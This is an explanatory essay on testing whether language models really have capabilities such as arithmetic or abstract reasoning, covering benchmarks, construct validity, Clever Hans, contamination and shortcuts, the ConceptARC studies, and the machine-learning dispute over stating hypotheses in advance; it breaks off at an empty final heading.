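# How to test whether a language model "does math" or has "learned" a skill

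## What must be specified before "the model does math" can be tested

When a language model answers math questions correctly, people often say that it "does math" or that it has "learned" to add, reason or prove theorems. These are capability claims, meaning claims that a model can do a kind of task in general, beyond the items it was tested on. Correct answers support a capability claim, but a model can also produce them by recalling a stored solution or relying on an accidental feature of the questions. Testing the claim therefore starts with rewriting it as a hypothesis specific enough to make a prediction that could be wrong.

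### Language models and benchmarks

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its numerical parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. Most developers then train the model further on example conversations, on people's ratings of its answers, or by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which the model generates solutions and an automatic check rewards those with correct final answers. When a person enters a prompt, the software picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Many current models also write out long intermediate working before they answer, and some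 can run code.

This procedure does not determine what the parameters end up containing. They could store particular answers, a general method for adding, or a mixture that varies with the kind of question. A model's errors can still reflect its training text. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 made more errors on tasks whose correct output was unlikely to occur in its training text than on equivalent tasks with a likelier output, a difference that a pocket calculator would not show.

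Researchers mostly judge models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyses a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Researchers infer the phenomenon from the task and the metric, which they can observe directly.

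Even a modest inference, from the score to further problems of the same sort, needs assumptions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set them out. The score is an average over the n items of the test,

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The quantity of interest is the expected error R, the average miss rate over the whole population of problems. R̂ is a good estimate of R if the test items are independent of the model (so that nobody trained the model on them), if they are independent draws from one and the same distribution, and if there are enough of them. Reasoning appears nowhere in these conditions. A benchmark that meets them all gives a sound estimate of how often the model will succeed on more problems from the same source, and it leaves problems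 from other sources open. Bean and colleagues give the case of AIME, an American competition that students sit without calculators. Its authors choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score there does not predict success on the same problems with large, awkward numbers.

### What "does math" and "learned" can mean

The phrase "does math" covers at least four claims, and a result that refutes one of them can leave the others standing.

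| What the speaker may mean | What the claim covers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives right sums | Questions like those in the test, at some stated rate | A much lower rate on fresh questions from the same source |
| The model applies a procedure to any input | Every input of the right form, such as whole numbers of any length | Systematic failure on some class of inputs |
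| The model writes valid proofs | Whole arguments, step by step | A right final answer that rests on a false step |
| The model finds new results | Questions that nobody had settled | An earlier source for the result, or an error in it |

The claims in each row need different kinds of evidence. "Any input" is a universal claim, so no number of successes proves it, but one systematic class of failures refutes it. Whether occasional slips also refute it depends on the error rate it allows, which whoever makes the claim must state. A procedure that gets 1% of digits wrong will get about 82% of 20-digit sums fully right, but only about 37% of 100-digit sums. "Finds new results" can be established by a single correct proof that nobody had before, though that proof is little evidence of how often the model will find another.

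"Learned" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that training changed the model's parameters so that it can do something new. It may mean that a few worked examples in the prompt gave the model a method it lacked, without changing its parameters. Or the prompt may only have led the model to use a method it already had, in which case "learned" is the wrong word. To support a claim about training, a researcher has to compare the same model before and after training under the same prompts, and try several prompts on the earlier version in case it already had the skill. To support a claim about examples in the prompt, the researcher has to test one fixed model with and without the examples, and separate the effect of the information in them from their effect as a reminder of a method the model already had.

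*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) reports a distinction drawn by the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen about coaching pupils for a test. If coaching improves the pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test still measures intellectual functioning; if it improves only their scores, the test was a poor measure of it. The same check applies to a model that improves on a benchmark after training on similar items.

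### Why a correct answer does not prove the claim

Solving a problem does not prove that a model reasons, even if any model that reasons would solve it. The common argument that it does is invalid, because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Logicians call this error affirming the consequent. For example, suppose that if Anna took the train, she is home by noon. Finding her home by noon doesn't prove she took the train, because she may have driven.

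Success can still be evidence, but how strong it is depends on how probable the success would have been under the other explanations. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds of "reasoning" against "recall" by the probability of a correct answer if the model reasons, divided by the probability of a correct answer if it recalls. For a famous problem with solutions all over the web, both probabilities might be 0.9, so the ratio is 1 and a correct answer leaves the odds unchanged. For a problem written yesterday, the probability might be 0.9 under reasoning and 0.1 under recall, so a correct answer multiplies the odds by nine.

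A model that fails a problem may still be able to reason. The argument that it does not reason is valid in form: if the model reasons, it will solve this problem; it did not solve it; so it does not reason. But the first premise is nearly always false as stated, because a model that reasons could misread the question, run out of room for its working, or give the right answer in a format that the scoring program rejects. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a prediction in psychology rests on a chain of assumptions, any of which may be at fault when the prediction fails. A failed problem counts against "it reasons" only as far as someone has checked the other assumptions.

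### The steps of a test

Six steps turn a capability claim into something testable. Adding whole numbers will serve as the example.

1. Name the skill and the range of inputs. Here: adding two whole numbers of up to 20 digits each, in ordinary decimal notation, without a calculator or code.
2. State the claim as a prediction. The model will get at least 95% of randomly drawn pairs right at every length in the range.
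3. List the rival explanations, meaning other accounts of the same correct answers. The model might recall sums from its training text, or the software around it might pass the question to a calculator.
4. Find a condition where the claim and a rival predict different results. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a random pair will almost certainly be absent from any training text. Recall of whole sums predicts failure there, and a working procedure predicts success.
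5. Add a control, a comparison condition that differs only in the factor under test. If long sums fail, the tester can ask the model simply to copy 20-digit numbers. A model that cannot copy them has trouble with long strings, and its failure says little about adding.
6. Say in advance what result would count against the claim, for instance a rate below 80% at any length.

The last step guards against people reconciling a vague claim with almost any result once they have seen it, though some machine-learning researchers consider such advance commitments unnecessary or even harmful. Under these steps, a pass shows only that the model did not recall whole sums. It does not show which procedure the model follows or whether that procedure would work at 200 digits.

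### Clever Hans

The classic case of such a test is Hans, a Berlin horse that drew crowds in 1904 by tapping out answers to sums with his hoof. He also appeared to read, spell and know the calendar. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to think. A committee led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for traditional tricks and found none. *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst's book on his own investigation, describes what happened when he varied the conditions.

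Pfungst's first decisive control was to make sure that nobody present knew the answer. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right. When the experimenters immediately repeated each test knowing the total, he got 29 of 31 right. Because the two kinds of trial alternated in the same session, fatigue or confusion could not explain the difference.

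Pfungst had said beforehand how he would interpret the results. If Hans answered correctly when no human knew the answer, it could only have come from the horse's own thinking, and von Osten would be vindicated. If Hans failed, that would mean he depended on some signal from the people around him, and the next task would be to find it.

The second control was a pair of large blinders. When Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he gave 2 right answers in 35 trials. When he could see the questioner with the blinders on, 89% of his answers in 56 trials were right, so the discomfort of the blinders was not the cause of his wrong answers. An earlier series with smaller blinders shows how a weak control misleads. In 39 of its 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had looked round the edge, and 72% of those answers were right. Anyone who counted these trials among the "unseen" ones,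 as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans could solve about half of his problems without seeing the questioner.

The signal was a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head, made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then showed that he could make Hans answer at will by making the movement on purpose, and could make him fail by withholding it. Hans still named the weekday correctly for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner did not know, but the horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew those four.

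Pfungst concluded flatly that Hans could not count or calculate, which goes slightly beyond what he had said failure would show. The controls show that the horse's answers came from watching people, and they leave no reason to credit him with arithmetic. They can't quite rule out some small ability that Hans never needed to use because he was rewarded for watching people. In practice, the burden of proof is on anyone who still claims he had one.

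A list of rival explanations is never complete, and other researchers often find a missing one. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, then mostly reached for the helper. The experimenters had controlled for simpler preferences, such as liking upward motion. In 2012, a second group, led by Damian Scarf, noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When Scarf's group moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants preferred the hinderer, and when both scenes had a bounce, they were evenly split. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI evaluations rarely go through such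 rounds of criticism and retesting.

### Memorisation, contamination and shortcuts

For a language model, the obvious counterpart to the questioner's head is the training text. Memorisation means producing an answer because it, or a near copy of the problem, was in the training data. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in that data. It breaks the condition that test items be independent of the model and so makes memorisation possible, but it does not show that memorisation happened. A model may still work out a problem that was in its training data. In a middle case, the exact question was not in the training data, and the model assembles an answer from similar questions and answers that were. Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. A search of the training data for exact copies will miss it.

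A shortcut is a feature that happens to go with the right answer in a test and lets a model score well without the intended skill. Mitchell's group looked for shortcuts in puzzles where the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must apply the same change to a new grid. Each puzzle turned on a simple concept, such as inside versus outside. The group gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models as text, with digits standing for colours, and asked for both the rule and the answer. When the models' grids were right, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people. Some of the unintended rules used the numerical values of the digits, which the puzzles' designers had meant to be arbitrary. A stated rule may not reflect the internal computation that produced the answer, but Mitchell argues that the rules almost always matched the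 models' grids, including the wrong ones. The result is therefore suggestive but not conclusive evidence about that computation.

A perturbation, a controlled change to a test item, can expose both memorisation and shortcuts. Mitchell and Martha Lewis restated letter puzzles such as "abc becomes abd, so what does pqrs become?" with a shuffled alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models of the time did much worse. The human results show that the changed items had not simply become harder for everyone.

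### Competence and performance

Competence is having an ability, and performance is showing it under particular test conditions. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they do not know it still exists. Later researchers argued that the babies know, but forget to search or cannot yet coordinate the movements. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about school tests. If pupils' errors show that many of them misread the questions, a low score no longer means that a pupil is weak at mathematics.

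A language model can do well on one measure of a skill and badly on another. Mitchell cites a 2024 paper by Hu and Frank in which small models gave higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked directly which sentences were grammatical. In her own group's grid puzzles, models that received the grids as pictures sometimes stated the right rule but got the dimensions of the grid wrong.

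People can misuse the distinction between competence and performance by blaming any failure on performance. That explanation is justified only when someone tests the supposed obstacle separately, as with the copying task for long numbers. Successes need the same scrutiny, because a model can get the right answer by a shortcut without having the competence.

### Three accounts of construct validity

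Psychologists call the ability a test is meant to measure a construct, and the degree to which a score is evidence about that ability is the test's construct validity. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, writes that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none", so "is this benchmark valid?" is a badly put question because it expects a yes or no. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, reports that the American professional bodies for testing agree on defining validity as the support that evidence and theory give to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Despite this consensus, there are three rival accounts of validity, and they set different requirements for the claim that a model reasons.

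Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network" of laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. A researcher validates a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them, and the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". Two people with different networks will rightly draw opposite conclusions from the same data, as happens in many arguments about whether models reason.

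Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes what the account would require for models. The researcher first writes down which tasks make up reasoning (continuing sequences, syllogisms, planning) and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. Human psychology provides a starting point, which is that reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each task, tests many models, and checks whether the scores correlate as the network predicts. If a model had very high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores, that would be a sign that either the benchmarks or the network is wrong. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so positive correlations are weak evidence for the network, and the test has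 to rely mostly on the predicted absences of correlation.

Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a test, rather than of the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this account to machine learning in four steps: define the intended inference, specify the conditions under which it would follow from the score, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Someone who says that a model reasons would have to state what follows from that, for example that a school can rely on the model to mark unfamiliar homework, and defend each assumption between the benchmark and the classroom. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* also counts the social consequences of using the scores as part of validity. Freiesleben objects that this makes validity very broad and leaves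 the construct itself, in this case reasoning, without much theory.

*The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives the strictest account. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. To claim that a benchmark measures reasoning, one would have to find something in the models that deserves to be called reasoning and show that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Even strong correlations would not be enough. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can currently meet this standard for reasoning, because studies of models' internals have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviour such as addition. He therefore prefers the nomological account.

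The choice between the accounts matters less for narrow claims. Cronbach and Meehl reserve construct validation for cases where no criterion or "universe of content" fully defines the quality being tested. Addition of whole numbers has such a universe, which consists of all pairs of whole numbers, with the right answers fixed by arithmetic. A tester can sample from it without a theory of intelligence. Reasoning has no such universe, so there is good reason to replace "it reasons" with a narrower claim where one is enough.

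### A worked example

Suppose that a model solves 90 of 100 problems from a public benchmark and 80 of 100 new problems that experts wrote in the same style. The hypothesis under test is that memorisation inflates the public score. The gap is 10 percentage points, and the first thing to ask is how far chance could have produced it. For two independent sets of problems, the standard error of the gap is

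√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.05,

or 5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.2 to 19.8 points. The data are thus compatible with almost no gap and with one of nearly 20 points. With 1,000 problems in each set and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the interval runs from about 6.9 to 13.1. Only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

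The larger samples establish that the model does worse on the new problems. They cannot tell us why, because the new problems may be harder. A control can separate the two explanations: a second model whose developers closed its training data before anyone published the public set. That model cannot have memorised either set, so any drop in its score reflects difficulty. Suppose it solves 700 of the 1,000 public problems and 620 of the new ones, a fall of 8 points. Difficulty then accounts for most of the first model's 10-point gap and leaves 2 points for memorisation. Those 2 points have an interval of their own, from about −3.2 to 7.2 if one treats the four scores as independent, so they may be nothing at all. (Both models answered the same problems, and an analysis that compares them problem by problem would usually narrow the interval.)

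The subtraction also assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when the models differ in strength. The first model's odds of answering correctly fell from 9:1 to 4:1, a factor of 2.25, while the control's fell by a factor of only about 1.4. Measured in odds, a good deal of the gap is still unexplained. The choice of scale would matter much less if the control model's public score were close to 90%.

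Whatever caused the gap, the model solved 80% of the problems that cannot have been in its training data. Memorising the public set could explain why the 90% score overstated the model's ability, but not how it solved these unseen problems.

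## The dispute in machine learning over stating hypotheses in advance

The six steps for testing a capability claim are routine in experimental psychology but contentious in machine learning, especially the step of saying beforehand what result would count against the claim. Some researchers consider the lack of such advance statements a serious weakness of the field. Others suspect that the field advanced quickly because it never adopted the statistical practices of psychology and medicine.

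### The case for stating hypotheses first

In their position paper *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, Forde and Paganini (2019) judged that machine-learning researchers "extremely rarely" formulate an explicit hypothesis before an experiment or test it statistically, though they did not count cases. They call the usual practice "explorimentation", or poking around to see what happens. They accept it as a way of finding ideas, but they think scientific work also requires researchers to write down, before collecting data, both the hypothesis and the null hypothesis that the supposed effect does not exist.

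Their model is particle physics, where experimenters compare the predictions of a new theory with those of the accepted one and estimate, before they take any data, how small an effect they could detect. Forde and Paganini imagine a machine-learning researcher doing likewise with a new activation function, the simple formula that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. The researcher first predicts the gain and then treats the result as

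observed performance = baseline performance + μ × predicted gain.

If μ is 1, the prediction was exactly right, and if μ is 0, the new function has no effect. The score also depends on things the researcher is not studying, such as the choice of dataset and the random numbers from which training starts, which physicists call nuisance parameters. A researcher who has not measured how much these alone change the score may be unable to tell μ = 1 from μ = 0. Forde and Paganini think it plausible that a significant percentage of the papers reporting record results have this problem. In a test of a language model, the wording of the prompt and the program that extracts the final answer are also nuisance parameters.

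Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, warn against "HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known). In machine learning, this can mean trying many ideas on a benchmark and writing up the one that worked as if it had been the plan from the start. If someone tries 20 useless ideas, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone testing a capability claim can make the same mistake by running a model on ten benchmarks and deciding, after seeing the scores, which three measure reasoning.

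In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists that Bell and Kampman cite, 54% admitted to HARKing and 67% to reporting results selectively. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they run the experiment. A stricter version is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the question and method and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Forde and Paganini cite a study of 127 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology, 61% of which had negative results. Some of these researchers may have chosen the format because their hypotheses were risky, but the figure shows that negative results do get published in this format.

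Bean and colleagues provide the kind of count that Forde and Paganini lacked, for language-model benchmarks. Their 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The reviewers found a definition of the ability being measured in 78.2% of the papers but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks started from a widely accepted definition. They found evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, comparisons between models and people in about a third, and uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only the 16% already mentioned.

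These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A team that builds a benchmark may also have no hypothesis to test, so the review doesn't measure how common HARKing is. But anyone who later predicts that a model will "reason" on the benchmark needs a definition of reasoning, and more often than not there is no accepted one. Where researchers cannot agree on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what the ability excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

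### Mitchell's principles and the ConceptARC study

Melanie Mitchell takes her proposals from the study of babies and animals. In her keynote essay she gives six principles for evaluating the cognitive abilities of a model:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in what you study. (A monkey that appears to be smiling is terrified.)
2. Doubt hypotheses, including your own, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
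3. Vary the test items to see whether success is robust.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Consider competence as well as performance.
6. Analyse errors, and welcome negative results.

None of the six requires significance tests or preregistration. But the second presupposes a hypothesis, because a control can only rule out alternatives to a specific claim.

Her group's study of coloured-grid puzzles, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), applies most of these principles. It used ConceptARC, whose 480 test items cover 16 concepts and were designed to be easy for people. The group tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on text and on images. The researchers sorted the stated rules into three classes: the intended rule, an unintended rule that still fits all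 the demonstrations, and a rule that does not fit them.

In one puzzle, the solver has to delete the topmost and bottommost objects, and Claude stated this rule correctly. Gemini proposed ranking the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that represented their colour, and deleting the first two. That rule fits the demonstrations, but Gemini's grid was wrong. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude picked the second smallest of the least frequent digits, which happened to be right. Anyone who checked only the grids would have wrongly credited Claude with using the concept of a middle.

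The table gives the results with a medium allowance for reasoning and with access to Python.

| Model | Correct grids, text | Intended rule, among those | Correct grids, images | Intended rule, all image puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt, and o3 did as well when given the puzzles as text. But for over a quarter of its correct grids, o3 stated a rule other than the intended one, so its accuracy overstated how often it had found the intended rule. When given images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid, so their accuracy understated how often they had found it.

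The comparison with people is less secure than the usual summary of about 70% against about 90% suggests. The human figure leaves out rules that the researchers could not classify, which accompanied 18.8% of people's correct grids. Another 74.0% came with the intended rule, and 7.3% with an unintended or incorrect one. If all the unclassified rules were also unintended or incorrect, the human share of such rules would rise to about 26%, almost level with o3's 27%. That is unlikely, since some people will just have written carelessly, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 points. Beger and colleagues also concede that people given rows of digits might have used the same numerical shortcuts, which nobody has tested.

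One correct grid is weak evidence that a model has the right rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids. They tested open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Not every failure means a wrong rule, because a model that has the right rule and applies it correctly 90% of the time will complete all ten grids in only 35% of cases. The researchers also found that the models' internal states grouped the puzzles more by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by concept. They have not yet shown that the models use this grouping to find their answers.

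### A hypothesis is not a significance test

Much of the dispute over hypotheses is about one statistical procedure, null-hypothesis significance testing. The researcher assumes that there is no effect (the null hypothesis) and calculates the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that assumption holds. If the p-value is below a threshold, usually 5%, the researcher calls the result significant and rejects the null hypothesis.

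A researcher can state a hypothesis and test it without calculating a p-value. Pfungst did this with the horse Clever Hans, and the difference he found was so large that he didn't need one. Researchers can also calculate p-values without having predicted anything, by searching the data for a difference and testing whichever one they find.

The null hypothesis is also often too weak an alternative to test against. Hans's scores with questioners who knew the answers would have been significantly better than random tapping at any conventional threshold, yet he could not add. Rejecting random guessing does not rule out recall or a shortcut, which are the serious alternative explanations for most capability claims.

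Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) criticise significance testing on statistical grounds in *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*. The theory behind it assumes a random sample from a defined population, and nobody can say what population the usual benchmark datasets represent. They say that routine significance tests add little to a badly designed comparison, and that a reviewer who asks only whether a paper includes statistical tests is doing nearly the opposite of what the field needs. But they also want researchers to fix the design of their comparisons in advance and keep to it.

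### Recht's objections

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, is an outspoken critic of statistical rules in his field. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) attacks the checklist that authors must attach to every paper they submit to the NeurIPS conference. In 2021 the checklist had one line about error bars. By 2024 it had a long paragraph on how to calculate and describe them, and the whole checklist ran to 3,800 words. Recht questions whom this helps. People tell him that error bars matter now because some tests of language models are so small. AIME, for instance, has 15 questions. Recht concludes the opposite, because a researcher can read all 15 answers and it is interesting if a machine solves even one.

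He is right about the claim that a model can solve a competition problem at all. Showing that takes one solution and some assurance that the model did not copy it, and an error bar adds nothing. But people also use such tests to say that one model is better than another. If one solves 13 of 15 problems and the other 11, the lead is 13 percentage points and its standard error is about 14, treating the two scores as independent. Reading the answers may show why the lower-scoring model failed, but not whether it would fail more often on the next 15 problems.

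Jessica Hullman disagreed with Recht's side, objecting that those who reject the checklist offer no other way to match claims to evidence. In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), she wondered why people dismissed fuller reporting of uncertainty as a "weird obsession". She does not champion significance testing, and *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (2022) describes how rarely she could convince computer scientists that its problems might affect their own research.

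Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, replied that mandatory significance testing is a fast way to stifle progress, and that nobody would have built anything in machine learning by following classical statistics. In textbook statistics, researchers should limit their use of a test set, because repeated use lets them tune their models to its chance features. Machine-learning researchers instead published their test sets and competed on them for years. The best evidence for Recht's view is a 2019 experiment in which he and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but Koyejo (2026), in *Compass and certificate*, recounts that the models ranked highest on the old photographs still ranked highest on the new ones.

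So a practice that statisticians condemned did less damage than they had feared, but this doesn't show that significance tests would have stopped the field. Recht mocks the conference's organisers for calling their checklist experimental when they have no control group. His own history has no control group either, because nobody can compare machine learning as it is with a version in which researchers used more statistics.

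Recht also argues that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and for language models he is usually right. A sampling error comes from chance in which questions are included, and it shrinks as the test grows. A systematic error, such as contamination or a shortcut, distorts the result however many questions there are. A test of a million questions copied from the training data would have a tiny error bar, but its estimate would be worthless. But this is a reason to state hypotheses, because contamination and shortcuts are rival explanations that a tester can rule out only by comparing their predictions with those of the capability claim. Forde and Paganini give systematic uncertainty as much weight as statistical uncertainty, so the two sides disagree less here than their tone suggests.

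Recht would replace statistical rules with a single norm of open code, open data and open models. Anyone who doubts a result could then run the code, and competition on shared data would show which methods work. Hullman's complaint is not quite fair to him, because this is an alternative and it has served the field well. But it has two weaknesses when the question is whether a model has a general ability.

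Rerunning code reproduces a result together with its errors. Bell and Kampman distinguish getting the same result by the same method from reaching the same conclusion by an independent method. If contamination has inflated a score, everyone who repeats the evaluation will get the same inflated score. Open training data would let them look for the leak, but the companies that make the leading models keep their data secret, and Recht himself acknowledges this obstacle to the proposal. He thinks that researchers who prompt closed models are studying proprietary software, that even open-weight models are of limited use to them when the training text is unknown, and that studying small models trained from scratch on other data reveals nothing about large language models. Testers who cannot inspect the training data have to argue from behaviour, so they need to state what behaviour each explanation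 predicts.

Competition does not reliably remove mistaken papers either. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a formal place to correct them. Its premise is that conferences accept and even highlight flawed work, and that critics have no official recourse, so they take their disputes to venues where nobody impartial can settle them.

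### Rankings that hold while scores move

Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks while conceding nearly everything their critics say about the scores. Model rankings carry over between datasets to a surprising degree, although accuracy does not carry over even to a similar dataset. Researchers found that models rank much the same on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. They then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. This is enough for a researcher to choose which of two designs to develop further, without a theory of vision or a significance test.

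Mondorf and colleagues found something similar with language models. Average accuracy was 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31% on their new ones, but the models' ranking hardly changed. They cannot tell how much of the drop is due to contamination of the old puzzles, because some of the new ones may be harder.

Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models in general. The designs in the ImageNot experiment all trained on the same data, while language models train on different and mostly undisclosed text, so a worse model can rank higher because its training included more material like the test. He proposes training every model further on the same task data before comparing them. In benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top, which Hardt explains by analogy with voting systems. Rankings of older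 methods can be unstable too. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for predicting patients' survival in which almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, metric and way of averaging.

Even a perfectly stable ranking of models would not settle whether any of them has the capability being tested. Suppose von Osten had owned ten horses and ranked them by their arithmetic scores. The order might have been the same every week, with the horse best at watching people always first. Hardt's argument shows that researchers can choose between models without a hypothesis about what the models are doing, but it gives no reason to believe a claim about what they are doing.

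### Exploration without a hypothesis

Researchers who must state a hypothesis in advance may miss unexpected results, a risk that Herrmann and colleagues take seriously. They distinguish exploratory research, which looks for patterns in unfamiliar territory and ends in hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests an existing hypothesis. They argue that most experimental work in machine learning is exploratory but presented as confirmatory. They see the two as ends of a continuum, and suggest that the field may be too young for the strictest confirmatory work. They want more of both: exploration that aims at understanding instead of a higher score, and neutral comparisons by people who did not invent any of the methods.

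Forde and Paganini also accept exploration as a starting point, but they and Herrmann's group object to presenting it as a test. Bell and Kampman add that some work, such as searching for good training settings, is hard to preregister, and they recommend clearly marking which experiments were preliminary.

The ConceptARC study contains examples of both kinds of work. While reading the models' rules, Beger and colleagues noticed that the rules often mentioned cells and rows where people mentioned objects and shapes. They listed such words and counted them, which confirmed the impression. Because they had chosen the words after reading the rules, they call this analysis preliminary.

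They had also noticed the rules that exploited the digits standing for colours. This suggested that models had adapted to the standard digit code. If so, their scores should fall when other symbols replaced the digits. The group tested this prediction with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the better-known benchmark on which ConceptARC is modelled. The model solved 77% and 81% of the puzzles in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% in two runs with symbols such as "!" and "?". The group had drawn the prediction from one set of data and tested it on another, where it could have failed. The experiment still lacks a control like the copying task for long numbers, because rows of punctuation may be harder for the model to handle.

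### Negative findings that expire

Mitchell reports that people tell sceptics like her not to bother publishing negative results, because AI is improving so fast. ConceptARC's history lends this some support. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), GPT-4 solved 25% of the puzzles in the original study and people solved 91%. Two years later, o3 solved 77% and people solved 73%, though this human figure counts only first attempts and so isn't comparable with the earlier one. Anyone who concluded in 2023 that language models could not do such puzzles was soon wrong. o3 is now an old model too, and its rate of unintended rules is no guide to the rate in current models. Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, goes further and calls papers invalid if they claim that models can't do something.

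Only the general claim is out of date. It is still true that GPT-4, with a particular prompt, solved a quarter of those puzzles. A hypothesis that specifies the model, the prompt and the range of problems does not become false when a better model appears, and other researchers can run the same test on the better model. The strength of positive findings also depends on when the test was run. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so a high score on it today is weaker evidence than the same score would have been then. Mitchell replies that her critics are using speculation about the future to reject studies of current models.

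The pace of progress is a better argument against slow procedures than against stating hypotheses in advance. Researchers can write down a prediction and the date in an afternoon. But if a journal spends months reviewing a registered report before the experiment begins, they may end up testing a model that hardly anyone still uses.

### What to require, and of whom

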